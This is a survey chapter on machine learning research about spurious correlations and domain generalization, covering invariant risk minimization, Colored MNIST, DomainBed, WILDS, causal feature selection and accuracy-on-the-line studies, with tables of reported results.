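Even when the data determine the right answer, there may be no practical algorithm for finding it. ICP, for example, searches over all subsets of the variables, which soon becomes impractical as the number of variables grows. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (2025) shows that deciding whether a non-trivial invariant solution exists is NP-hard, even for linear relations and two environments, so no efficient algorithm works in every case unless P = NP. The paper also offers a fast method that works under additional conditions. A tunable parameter moves its solution gradually from the most predictive one to the causal one.

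NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, which might be rare. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, construct randomly generated problems that are hard on average, given one assumption. They start from a task in which the label depends on a single hidden direction in high-dimensional data, involving only a few of the variables. They assume that no fast algorithm can find this direction from a reasonable amount of data, though an exhaustive search can. They then add one nuisance feature whose link to the label differs between environments. Finding the invariant predictor now also reveals the hidden direction, so a fast algorithm for finding the predictor would contradict the assumption.

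In this construction, the predictive feature is hard to find, while a simple comparison of covariances reveals the nuisance feature. The theorem therefore gives less reason for pessimism about cows and grass, where a network can learn either feature and the difficulty is making it prefer one. Zhou and colleagues also state that established hardness results motivate their assumption but do not imply it.

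Their second set of results concerns how different the environments are. They define a number γ that measures how far the average nuisance features, given the core features, shift between environments. If γ is zero, unlimited data may not identify the core features. Otherwise, in a linear model with Gaussian noise where the nuisance features are effects of the label, the number of examples needed from each environment is proportional to

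k(d − k) / (|E| γ²)

where d is the number of dimensions in the data, k the number of core dimensions and |E| the number of environments. Multiplying by |E| gives the total number of examples, which depends on γ but not on the number of environments. If the environments differ twice as much, a quarter of the data is enough.

So a few very different sources can be more useful than many similar ones, as Zhou and colleagues conclude. But the formula requires the environments to disturb every nuisance direction. The differences between |E| averages span at most |E| − 1 directions, so there must be more environments than nuisance dimensions, which is the threshold that Rosenfeld and colleagues found.

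### Stating what may change

One reply to these failures is to state assumptions about what is stable instead of trying to infer it from the data. In *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025) ask the user for a causal diagram that shows which variables influence which and marks those whose mechanisms may differ between the training sources and the target environment. Their method then calculates the highest error a given classifier could have in the target environment under any causal model that fits both the diagram and the data.

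The calculation is possible because, when variables have finitely many values, a finite list of response types can replace all the unobserved influences. Suppose the input X and the label Y are both binary and X influences Y. However complicated the hidden factors are, each case belongs to one of four types: Y is always 0, Y is always 1, Y copies X, or Y is the opposite of X. The hidden factors behind X make it 0 or 1. Eight probabilities, one for each combination of X's value and Y's type, then describe the whole system. If the diagram marks the mechanism of Y as shared between a source and the target, the probabilities of the four types must be the same in both. A computer searches the remaining possibilities for the one in which the classifier does worst. For larger problems, Jalaldoust and colleagues use neural networks to represent the possible models, and give a procedure that repeatedly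 adjusts a classifier to lower its worst-case error.

An example with twelve inputs shows why the causal predictor is not always the best choice. Ten of the inputs cause the label, but random noise also flips it 20% of the time. The eleventh input tracks that noise closely in the two source environments but not at all in the target. The twelfth is an effect of the label and copies it most of the time, by a mechanism that is the same in every environment.

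| Inputs the classifier uses | Error in source 1 | Error in source 2 | Error in the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten causes and the noise tracker | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| The ten causes | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| The effect of the label | 3% | 5% | 4% |

The first classifier fails as advocates of invariance warn. The causal one is perfectly stable, but it has about five times the error of the classifier that uses only an effect. Using only causes is safest if anything except the label's own mechanism may change, as in Arjovsky and colleagues' set of all environments. Someone who knows that the effect's mechanism won't change can do much better by using the effect, which is also why a doctor can rely on a symptom.

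The approach needs a diagram, and a wrong diagram gives a wrong bound. It also needs named variables, which pixels don't provide. But a diagram makes a person's knowledge of what should stay fixed easier to inspect than in IRM, where that knowledge enters through the choice of environments. Another person can object to any arrow or marked variable in the diagram. When the assumptions are too weak to guarantee a low error, the calculated bound is high.

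## Experiments with shortcuts planted by the researcher

A causal diagram for photographs is hard to draw because nobody knows in advance everything that will stay fixed. Researchers can avoid this problem by adding a shortcut to a standard dataset, choosing how reliable it is in each environment, and reversing it in the test. The drop in accuracy then shows how much the model relied on the shortcut.

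### Colored MNIST

The best-known dataset of this kind is Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues made from the MNIST handwritten digits. They built it in three steps:

1. Label the digits 0 to 4 "low" and the digits 5 to 9 "high".
2. Change 25% of the labels, chosen at random, to the opposite.
3. Colour each digit to match its label as it now stands, red for high and green for low, but use the wrong colour in a fixed share of cases. This share is 20% in the first training environment, 10% in the second and 90% in the test.

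A classifier that uses only the digit's shape is right 75% of the time everywhere. One that uses only colour is right 80% and 90% of the time in training, but only 10% of the time in the test. Arjovsky and colleagues trained small networks on this data and averaged the results over ten runs:

| Method | Accuracy in training | Accuracy in the test |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
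| ERM on greyscale pictures | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible invariant predictor | 75% | 75% |

ERM learned mostly the colour. IRM's training accuracy was about 17 points lower than ERM's, but its test accuracy was far higher, though not quite as high as that of a network trained without the colours.

This result depends on the label noise being large enough. Without any noise, the digit's shape would determine the label and the invariance constraint would have nothing to remove. When shape and colour point to different labels, the best guess follows whichever is wrong less often. Colour is wrong in 15% of the pooled training pictures, so with plenty of data, ERM's answers should follow the shape if the label noise is below 15% and the colour if it is above.

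In Colored MNIST, a quarter of all sevens are labelled "low", and most of those sevens are green. Few labelled photo datasets are like this. The design is closer to tasks such as predicting which patients will fall ill, where the features a model is meant to use leave much of the outcome unexplained.

### Choosing settings without the test data

Arjovsky and colleagues also chose settings in a way that favored IRM over ERM. As Kamath and colleagues point out, Arjovsky's team trained IRM networks with many random settings and kept the one with the highest accuracy in its worst environment, including the test environment. They chose ERM's settings arbitrarily. Someone preparing for an unknown environment could not select a network this way, and IRM's settings can vary widely. In this experiment, the penalty weight λ started at 1 and jumped, after 50 to 250 of the 501 training steps, to a value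 between a hundred and a million.

Kamath and colleagues reran both methods 100 times with random settings from the same ranges, and compared all the runs instead of the best one. They measured half the average squared error in the test environment. The ideal ERM predictor scores 0.985, a predictor that always outputs zero scores 0.5, and the best invariant predictor scores 0.375. IRM still clearly beat ERM on this dataset, though it did not quite reach 0.375. But the IRM network that did best on the training objective had a test error well above 0.5, so the training data did not show which networks had IRM's advantage.

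They then used the error rates from their two-bit counterexample, and IRM no longer did better than ERM but about equally well. In theory IRM should have done worse, and this failure was clearer with a network that processed the digit and the colour separately.

### Swapping the digit and the colour

The IRM objective doesn't refer to digits, so swapping the roles of digit and colour should make IRM rely on colour instead of the digit. One can build the swapped dataset by choosing a colour at random for each picture, labelling red pictures "high" and green ones "low", and changing 25% of the labels. The digit is then chosen to disagree with the resulting label 20% of the time in the first training environment, 10% in the second and 90% in the test.

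Colour now predicts the label correctly 75% of the time in every environment, while the digit does so 80% and 90% of the time in the training environments and 10% of the time in the test. The best invariant predictor therefore uses only colour, so it labels a red 2 as high and a green 9 as low. It scores 75% in the test, while a classifier that reads the digits correctly scores 10%.

Kamath and colleagues note that in the two-bit theory, making colour the invariant feature gives the original problem with the names of the two features exchanged. They included versions of this swap in their network experiments. IRM with the true environments also succeeded on the similar swap in Lin and colleagues' coloured digits.

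The preference for shape in the original experiment therefore came from the people who designed it. They held the digit's error rate constant, varied the colour's and reversed the colour in the test because they already regarded the digit as the thing to recognize. Someone applied the same knowledge more directly by deleting the colours for the greyscale network, which did better. Colored MNIST shows that IRM can use a difference in error rates to produce a classifier that mostly ignores colour, but not that invariance leads to human concepts, because the method would have worked equally well with colour as the concept to learn.

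A defender of invariance can reply that nobody sets the error rates in nature. A cow keeps its shape when it walks from grass onto sand, and perhaps most features that people care about are also stable across environments. That may be true, but a dataset whose error rates the researcher chose cannot test whether natural features are this stable.

### Features the network already had

When a network trained with ERM fails on reversed data, it may never have learned the core feature, or may have learned it but given it too little weight. Polina Kirichenko, Pavel Izmailov and Andrew Gordon Wilson separated these possibilities in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022). An image classifier typically computes many features, and its last layer uses weighted sums of them to produce an answer. The researchers trained a network with ERM, froze the earlier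 layers, and fitted a new last layer on a small set of pictures in which the shortcut did not predict the label.

One test used Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto photographs of land or water. In the training set, 95% of each kind of bird appear on the matching background. Retraining only the last layer on a few hundred balanced pictures raised accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background from about 75% to about 93%. The frozen features were therefore already good enough to tell the birds apart, though earlier training on ImageNet, which contains many birds, may partly explain this.

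In a follow-up, *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022), Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues found that once the last layer was retrained, features from ordinary training did about as well as features from methods designed to resist shortcuts. The network's architecture and earlier training mattered more. In *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (2023), Qiu and colleagues retrained the last layer without background labels by giving extra weight to pictures that the first network handled badly. This works if the first network relied on the wrong feature. Creager and colleagues' method for inferring environments makes the same assumption.

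A balanced sample serves the same purpose as the separate environments in IRM, and somebody still has to know to balance the background. But this takes little human guidance, because the network had already learned to represent the birds and the sample only had to determine which of its features to use. The same may be true of the agent in the coin game.

### Shortcuts in text

Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, also froze a network and trained only a final layer, but with IRM. They passed each text through DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, and averaged its output into a list of 768 numbers. They trained one linear layer on these lists with ERM and another with IRM, so any difference between their results came from the objective, not the features.

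The tasks were to predict whether readers found a book review helpful, which of four topics a news article belonged to, and whether a film description was of a thriller or a romance. For each task, Grunenwald and colleagues created a shortcut in three ways:

- Label-generated: they inserted a word such as "moon" or "sun" before every common function word, such as "the" or "of". The word matched the label 70% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, and never in the test. They also made 20% of the training labels wrong.
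- Confounding: a hidden variable altered some of the labels and also determined the inserted word. The word misreported the hidden variable 1% or 10% of the time in training, and always in the test.
- Selection bias: they inserted nothing, but chose texts in which an existing feature pointed to the right label 70% or 90% of the time. For reviews this feature was the star rating, and for the other two tasks it was length. In the test it always pointed to a wrong label.

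IRM had the higher test accuracy in all nine cases:

| Shortcut | Reviews: ERM, IRM | News: ERM, IRM | Films: ERM, IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-generated | 11.7%, 67.2% | 41.7%, 79.8% | 14.7%, 72.8% |
| Confounding | 50.1%, 63.8% | 24.4%, 69.9% | 62.2%, 69.1% |
| Selection bias | 54.4%, 72.1% | 75.6%, 83.6% | 20.9%, 70.1% |

On data like the training data, IRM was 2 to 12 points less accurate than ERM. Its advantage in the test grew as the two training environments became more different, and it had none when they were identical.

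The size of these gains is uncertain for two reasons. Grunenwald and colleagues, like Arjovsky and colleagues, chose the penalty weight based on accuracy on reversed data, though several other weights gave similar results. The figures for confounding also conflict with the paper's results from the search for a penalty weight. In those results, ERM beats IRM under confounding on all three tasks and at every level of label noise, although the accompanying text describes IRM as ahead throughout. The evidence for the other two kinds of shortcut is more consistent.

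The same search shows how much label noise matters. In the news task with label-generated shortcuts, ERM scored 80.7% on reversed data with no label noise and 30.9% when a quarter of the labels were wrong. IRM, with the penalty weight used in the main experiments, scored 73.3% and 80.5% under the same conditions, so ERM did better than IRM when the labels were clean. In the other two tasks, ERM did worse than IRM even with clean labels, scoring 41% on reviews and 52% on films. Those labels are harder to predict from the text, so the shortcut still helps predict them.

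Two further experiments used more meaningful shortcuts. The first took real biographies and asked which of two professions a person had, one mostly male and the other mostly female. Gender matched the profession's majority 99% of the time in one training environment, 80% in the other, and never in the test. The association between gender and profession is real, but the researchers chose its strength in each training environment and reversed it completely in the test. A quarter of the training labels were wrong. Across ten pairs of professions, test accuracy averaged 43% for ERM and 79% for IRM. For attorneys and paralegals, whose biographies are very similar, IRM got only 47%, slightly below chance.

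The second experiment replaced names in 5% of film reviews, putting Morgan Freeman into positive ones and Adam Sandler into negative ones. The names matched the sentiment every time in one environment and 85% of the time in the other. Grunenwald and colleagues then tested each classifier on reviews with the matching name, the opposite name or no inserted name:

| Name in the review | ERM | IRM with a strong penalty |
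|---|---|---|
| Matches the sentiment | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| None inserted | 75.9% | 71.6% |
| Opposite to the sentiment | 57.4% | 67.1% |

IRM's accuracy varied much less, but the classifier still used the names. Inserting Adam Sandler's name raised IRM's accuracy on positive reviews by about 5 points, and inserting Morgan Freeman's lowered it on negative reviews by about 15. The penalty had reversed one association and left much of the other in place. The two effects partly cancelled in the average, which made the classifier look more invariant than it was. With a weaker penalty, the classifier relied more on the names, but its overall accuracy was slightly higher than ERM's, at 74.5% against 73.9%.

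### Training against some shortcuts and testing on others

In all these experiments, the researchers knew which shortcut they wanted the model to avoid. It would be more useful if training against known shortcuts also taught a model to avoid ones nobody had thought of. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, tested this on vision-language models that answer multiple-choice questions about pictures.

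Yang and colleagues began with 55,911 questions from existing benchmarks, of which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, got 11,225 wrong. They then used GPT-4o to pick out the errors that appeared to come from a spurious correlation, and human reviewers accepted 194. In one example, a person holds an umbrella on a sunny day and the model answers that it is raining. For each question, they generated ten pictures with the misleading feature and ten without it, keeping the right answer the same. They kept the question if the feature lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more. This left 124 shortcuts, each with one original picture and ten synthetic ones that contain the misleading feature.

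Yang and colleagues tested 15 models, and none scored above 37.9% on the original pictures, where random guessing would score 40.7%. On ordinary questions from the same benchmarks, the same models scored between 64% and 85%. The scores on the original pictures are low partly because Yang and colleagues selected the questions from GPT-4o's mistakes, and GPT-4o scored only 15.3%. Many of the other models evidently make the same mistakes. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems.

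The more informative experiment divided the shortcuts into separate groups for training and testing. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned two smaller models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Llama-3.2-11B, on about 70% of the shortcuts and tested them on shortcuts they had not seen:

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen: unseen shortcuts | Qwen: ordinary questions | Llama: unseen shortcuts | Llama: ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
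| None | 35.2% | 81.2% | 41.6% | 73.4% |
| Ordinary questions | 34.4% | 79.8% | 48.8% | 71.2% |
| Original shortcut pictures | 45.6% | 81.4% | 59.2% | 66.5% |
| Synthetic shortcut pictures | 78.4% | 67.2% | 80.0% | 56.8% |
| Synthetic pictures and ordinary questions | 64.8% | 74.5% | 71.2% | 64.7% |

Training on synthetic pictures more than doubled Qwen's accuracy on unseen shortcuts but lowered its score on ordinary questions by 14 points. Yang and colleagues interpret the gain as a general skill of attending to the whole scene, and the loss as a sign that models rely on shortcuts for some of their ordinary performance.

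In every shortcut question the most tempting answer is wrong, so a model could also improve by learning to reject whatever the most prominent object suggests. That habit would help on unseen shortcuts but hurt on ordinary questions, where an umbrella usually does mean rain. Some of the gain from fine-tuning may also come from learning to favour option B. Ye, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Unbiased Visual Reasoning with Controlled Visual Inputs* that B is correct in more than 60% of SpuriVerse questions, so a model that always answered B would beat all 15 models in the original comparison.

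Ye and colleagues shuffled the options to remove this pattern and tried a different remedy. In their system, a language model that cannot see the picture sends simple questions to a vision model, such as whether there is a bicycle, and works out the answer from the replies. The vision model does not answer questions that call for interpretation. This limits how much information reaches the language model, much as Ahuja and colleagues' information bottleneck does. Ye and colleagues trained the language model by reinforcement learning on 641 questions, none of them from SpuriVerse, and rewarded it only for correct final answers.

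When Qwen2.5-VL-7B supplied the vision, accuracy on SpuriVerse rose from 37.5% to 53.8%. Ordinary fine-tuning of the whole vision-language model on the same questions lowered it to 34.8%, and reinforcement learning on the whole model raised it to 44.5%. Accuracy on a benchmark of everyday scenes stayed about the same (76.4% against 75.3%). The improvement on SpuriVerse is smaller than the one Yang and colleagues report, but it did not require examples of the shortcuts in SpuriVerse or lower accuracy on everyday scenes.

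More recent work suggests that the loss on ordinary questions can be avoided in other ways. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a method for removing links between objects and backgrounds from trained models, including the newer Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. It reports fewer errors from such links on several benchmarks, including Waterbirds, with overall performance the same or better in most settings.

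## Benchmarks and studies on data from real sources

Domain-generalization benchmarks use labelled data for one task, collected from several places or in several styles. Researchers train a model on all the sources but one and measure its accuracy on the source they held out. Because they don't choose which feature will be stable, as they do when they plant a shortcut, these benchmarks can test whether the features people care about are more stable than the rest.

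People supplied most of the labels in these datasets, so accuracy on a new source partly measures whether a model has learned a concept as people apply it. PACS contains seven kinds of object in photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. A pencil sketch of a dog has no fur or colour, and it counts as a dog only because people see one in it. A model that learns from the other three styles and labels sketches correctly has matched human judgment where texture and background help little. The measure is only partial because a model can give the right label for a reason no person would accept, as long as that reason still works on the new source.

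### DomainBed

By 2020 researchers had published more than thirty methods for domain generalization, but had tested them on different datasets, with different networks and different ways of choosing settings. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine algorithms under equal conditions, using a new set of programs and datasets called DomainBed. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had both co-written the paper that introduced IRM, one of the nine algorithms.

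DomainBed began with seven image datasets. Two of them, Colored MNIST and Rotated MNIST, consist of altered digits. In Rotated MNIST, the digits are turned by a different angle in each source. The other five are PACS, VLCS (photographs from four older collections), Terra Incognita (Beery and colleagues' camera-trap pictures from four locations), and Office-Home and DomainNet, which both show everyday objects in several styles. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held back each source in turn, tried 20 random settings for every algorithm, and ran the study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

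Someone then has to choose among the 20 settings without seeing the new source. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argued that a method is incomplete until its designers say how to do this, and they compared three ways:

- Pooled validation: set aside a fifth of each training source, and choose the settings with the highest accuracy on all of this data together. This assumes that the new source resembles the training sources.
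- Leave one source out: train without one of the training sources, test on it, repeat for each of them, and choose the settings with the best average. This assumes that the new source comes from the same population of sources.
- Oracle: choose the settings that do best on data from the new source. Nobody could do this in practice, but it gives an idea of how much better choices might achieve.

The averages below are accuracies on the held-back source. The last column leaves out Colored MNIST.

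| How the settings were chosen | All seven datasets: ERM, IRM | Colored MNIST: ERM, IRM | Other six: ERM, IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled validation | 67.0%, 66.0% | 52.0%, 51.8% | 69.5%, 68.4% |
| Leave one source out | 63.8%, 62.9% | 34.2%, 36.3% | 68.7%, 67.3% |
| Oracle | 68.9%, 69.2% | 58.5%, 70.2% | 70.7%, 69.0% |

IRM beat ERM on average only when the settings were chosen using data from the new source, and that lead came entirely from Colored MNIST. Whichever way Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose the settings, neither IRM nor any of the other seven methods beat ERM's average by more than one point.

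Their description of the datasets suggests why ERM and IRM tie. They write that in every dataset except Colored MNIST, the source changes which pictures appear but probably doesn't affect how a picture relates to its label. By the annotation argument, the whole picture is then an invariant representation, so the constraint has nothing to remove. The tie is therefore roughly what the theory predicts for pictures that people have labelled consistently.

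With pooled validation, ERM correctly classified only 47% of the camera-trap pictures at new locations and 41% of the DomainNet pictures in new styles, so a tie with ERM does not show that ERM had learned the right concepts. ERM did beat the best previously published results on four datasets, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz credit to a larger network, careful tuning and strong data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of each picture. They cropped and mirrored pictures, distorted the colours and turned some grey. They describe augmentation as a way of removing features, since a network trained with the same label on every altered copy learns to ignore whatever the alterations change. Augmentation also trains for invariance, but a person chooses the transformations instead of hoping that the sources will supply them.

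Medical data gave a similar result. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) added shortcuts to clinical data and reversed them in the test data. Methods designed for new domains clearly beat ERM only when the shortcut was so strong that ERM relied on it completely and did worse than chance. Even then, they did much worse than a model trained on data without the shortcut.

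### WILDS and large pretrained models

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz doubted that all their datasets were realistic, since anyone who wanted to classify cartoons could simply label a few cartoons. WILDS, a collection that Pang Wei Koh and colleagues released in 2021, uses differences that developers actually face. Its tasks include:

- recognizing what a satellite picture shows, with training pictures from 2002 to 2013 and test pictures from 2016 to 2018, scored on the region of the world where the model does worst
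- naming the animal in pictures from camera traps that were not in the training set
- finding tumours in slides of tissue from a new hospital, which stains and photographs its slides differently
- detecting toxic comments that mention different demographic groups

The labels again depend largely on human judgment, though experts make the judgments about tumours. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that several studies had found no method that consistently beats ERM on DomainBed or WILDS.

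Scores have risen greatly since 2020, mainly through pretraining. HyperAI's leaderboard *Domain Generalization On Domainnet* lists several systems that score 62% to 65.5% on DomainNet, where ERM scored 41% in the original study. Most of them build on CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions from the web. The leading entry, PromptStyler, is "source-free", meaning it doesn't train on any pictures from the benchmark's sources. These systems also use larger networks than the original study did, so the scores don't isolate the effect of the pretraining data.

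This progress gives little support to the idea of comparing labelled sources, but it doesn't count against invariance either. The web contains photographs, paintings and sketches of the same things, often with the same words beside them. A model that learns to match them all with "dog" has to find something that stays the same across styles, even though the pictures aren't labelled by source. Its training data also includes many sketches, so sketches aren't a new source when it is tested. High scores on DomainNet therefore show that the model applies human labels across many styles, but they reveal less about what it would do in conditions that its training data lacked.

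### Do causal features travel better?

It is hard to tell which features a network uses in pictures. Tables of data about people have named columns, so researchers can choose the features a model uses. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, did this for 16 tasks, such as predicting income, unemployment, voting, diabetes and death in hospital. Each dataset had natural domains, which for diabetes were racial groups.

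They sorted the features by consulting published research, government institutions and a doctor. For diabetes, the groups were:

| Group | Rule | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | The feature almost certainly affects the target, and an effect in the other direction is hard to argue for | education, sex, having smoked in the past |
| Arguably causal | All the causal features, plus those with a plausible effect on the target or with effects in both directions | obesity, diet, exercise |
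| Anti-causal | The target almost certainly affects the feature, and an effect in the other direction is hard to argue for | high blood pressure, heart disease, health insurance |

Nastl and Hardt then trained many kinds of model on each set of features and on all the features together, and chose settings by accuracy on the training domains. The main results used 42,000 models. In all 16 tasks, models with all the features had the highest accuracy in both the familiar and the new domains, within the margin of error. Models with the arguably causal features came next, and those with the causal features came last.

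In seven tasks, models that used only causal features lost significantly more accuracy in new domains than models that used all the features. They lost less only in predicting hospital deaths, where the causal model predicted the more common outcome for everyone. Five tasks had features that were effects of the target, and adding these to the causal features improved accuracy in new domains in all five. By themselves, the effects predicted no better than a constant guess in familiar domains, and in two of the tasks they did extremely badly in new ones.

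The strict causal sets were a weak test, though. In theory, a model is stable if it uses all the direct causes of the target, but these sets surely missed some. The diabetes set had four features and left out obesity, because diabetes treatment can also change a person's weight. The set for hospital deaths had five of 7,491 features. The arguably causal sets are a fairer test, since they were meant to cover every cause in the data. In 15 of the 16 tasks, they lost about as much accuracy as the full set, so using them did not improve stability.

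Nastl and Hardt checked whether a few misclassified features could explain the result. They removed causal features one at a time, added others to the arguably causal sets, and tried 500 random subsets of features for each task. The result differed in only one task, predicting whether a pupil would answer a question correctly. Some models did better in new domains without the feature that recorded which skill the question tested, such as rounding. That feature is almost certainly a cause of the answer, so the exception doesn't support the case for predicting from causal features.

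Algorithms that search for causes or invariance did no better than the features selected by hand. Eight tasks had enough training domains for IRM and four related methods, and none of these methods improved on ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features. Nastl and Hardt ran ICP on six tasks, and it returned causes in only one.

All of this is consistent with the theorems, whose guarantees are for the worst case under arbitrarily large changes to the inputs. In Nastl and Hardt's simulations, causal features did better only after a strong shift. Their results suggest that the differences between, say, American states or hospitals are usually milder. Nastl and Hardt also point out that social scientists rarely expect causal effects to be the same everywhere. For example, smaller classes improved students' results in Tennessee, but much less in California.

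A method can find causes without predicting better. *Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines* (Godon, Bauvin and colleagues, 2023) modifies an algorithm that builds a short list of yes-or-no conditions, all of which a case must meet. The modified version rejects a condition if the frequency of the label among the cases that condition rules out depends on the environment. On real datasets, it tended to pick out more causal features than the original algorithm. So invariance may be more useful for explaining why an outcome occurs than for predicting it in the next state.

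Most targets in these tables are recorded facts, such as a person's income, so the study tests whether causal features are stable enough to be worth using alone. It provides very little evidence about whether people share those features.

### Hidden causes that differ between sources

Nastl and Hardt suggest that their domains may just contain the same kinds of people in different proportions. In that case, the best predictor in one domain is also the best in the others, and one should use every feature that helps. In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) argue instead that there is a hidden confounder, an unrecorded variable that influences both the features and the outcome, and that its distribution changes from one domain to the next.

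An example with invented numbers shows how it can favour ordinary training. On the dairy farm, an extra kilogram of feed gives an extra litre of milk. Cold weather reduces the milk, and farmers in cold places give their cows more feed to compensate. Let the formula for each cow be

milk = 20 + feed − 3 × cold

| Farm | Cold (not recorded) | Average feed | Average milk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | 30 |
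| B | 2 | 12 | 26 |
| C | 4 | 14 | 22 |
| New farm | 6 | 16 | 18 |

Within each farm, more feed means more milk. Across the three training farms, milk yield is two litres lower for each extra kilogram of average feed. If cows on the same farm get similar amounts, an ordinary regression on the pooled records will learn the pattern across farms. It correctly predicts 18 litres for the new farm, while a model that keeps the true causal effect of feed and starts from the average of the three training farms predicts 30. But the regression would still rank the cows within a farm in the wrong order, and a farmer who believed it would feed them less.

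Reddy and colleagues ran a simulation with the same structure. The outcome rose with the feature in each environment, but a regression on the pooled data learned that it fell, as did IRM and two other methods designed for new domains. These methods could not find an invariant relation between feature and outcome because the relation was stable only when the hidden variable was known. Adding summary figures for each environment, such as the feature's average, led the regression to learn the right direction. In the dairy example, a farm's average feed indicates how cold the farm is. Adding another feature that carried information about the hidden variable improved predictions further. A farm's heating bill could be such a feature, even though it does not affect milk yield.

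This would explain why non-causal features helped Nastl and Hardt's models. Reddy and colleagues prove more generally that, under hidden confounding, the most informative predictions require relationships specific to each environment, so an invariant representation is not enough. They also report that hidden confounding is common in real tabular benchmarks and that models which learn more about these relationships tend to be more accurate in both old and new domains.

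It is hard to confirm that an unrecorded variable is responsible. Reddy and colleagues check whether the outcomes for given features, and the features for given outcomes, differ between domains. Hidden confounding can change both, but so can a difference in rules, as when two states have different requirements for food stamps. Each explanation may fit different tasks among the 16. Under either one, a developer who wants accuracy in a new state has a reason to keep features that a causal account would discard.

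### When accuracy at home and abroad rise together

All these comparisons could be flawed because the shortcut may still work on data from the new source. If cows stand on grass as often in the new country as in the old ones, a model that relies only on the grass will pass the test.

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) provides evidence that this is common. It compared the accuracy of more than 3,000 models on new data from the training source with their accuracy on data from another source. Plotted against each other on a suitable scale, the two accuracies fell close to a straight line. For satellite pictures in WILDS, the line accounted for 98% of the variation. Accuracy was usually lower on data from the other source, but by a predictable amount. Changing the type of network, the amount of data or the length of training moved a model along the line and hardly ever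 off it.

Shortcuts that fail in new environments should produce the opposite pattern. In Colored MNIST, for example, relying on colour raises accuracy in the training environments and lowers it in the test environment. Since benchmarks rarely show this pattern, many researchers concluded that harmful shortcuts are uncommon in practice.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, conclude the opposite, that the benchmarks are poor tests. They derive conditions under which a change of source reveals that a model relies on spurious features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears under these conditions. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (2024), an earlier paper from the same group, describes one such condition, that the non-causal correlations reverse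 in the new source or become much weaker relative to the noise. The 2025 paper audited the leading datasets and found that most still showed accuracy on the line. *Spawrious* (2023) had similarly criticized the satellite pictures in WILDS, whose test set contains later years but doesn't reverse the correlations in the training set.

The coin game shows why this matters for goals. Suppose someone tested the agents on hundreds of new levels that all had the coin at the right-hand end. Agents that were better at running and jumping would collect more coins in both the old and the new levels, whether they were trying to reach the coin or the wall. The scores would fall on a line, but no one could tell from them which goal an agent had learned.

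Accuracy on the line is still informative about the sources. If real hospitals, countries and years seldom reverse a correlation, a model that uses it will usually work, which may be what a developer cares about most. But such a benchmark does not show whether the model uses the same features as people. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) advises researchers to prefer benchmarks without accuracy on the line, which in effect means keeping only those in which shortcuts do harm. That advice suits someone testing a method against shortcuts, but benchmarks chosen this way cannot be used to learn how common harmful shortcuts are.

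### Testing the objection

Miller and colleagues also found exceptions to the line. Models with 95% accuracy on tumour slides from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on slides from a new one. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found that on the same slides, models that did better at the familiar hospitals sometimes did worse at the new one. They saw such reversals in four of five other real datasets. They warn that choosing a model by its accuracy on familiar data, as many benchmarks recommend, can therefore pick the wrong one.

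Wrong labels can also break the linear relationship between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on data from new environments. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the Wrong Line*, trained networks on coloured digits and on satellite pictures. With few wrong labels, the two accuracies rose together, but with many, one rose as the other fell. In the satellite task, the reversal disappeared if they stopped training before the network memorized the wrong labels. Using more data did not remove it. Whether IRM could beat ERM on several of the planted shortcuts also depended on label noise. Benchmark builders try to keep their labels clean, which may be one reason their datasets favour ordinary training.

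Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues tested the objection most directly, by asking whether an average over the whole new source hides cases where shortcuts do harm. They trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which examples from the new source each model got right. An algorithm then searched for a large subset of those examples on which models with higher accuracy at home had lower accuracy. They checked each subset with models that the search had not used. These are the largest subsets with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower:

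| Task | Examples from the new source | Largest such subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS (sketches) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |
| VLCS | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Terra Incognita | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Tumour slides, one hospital | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Tumour slides, another hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Toxic comments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |

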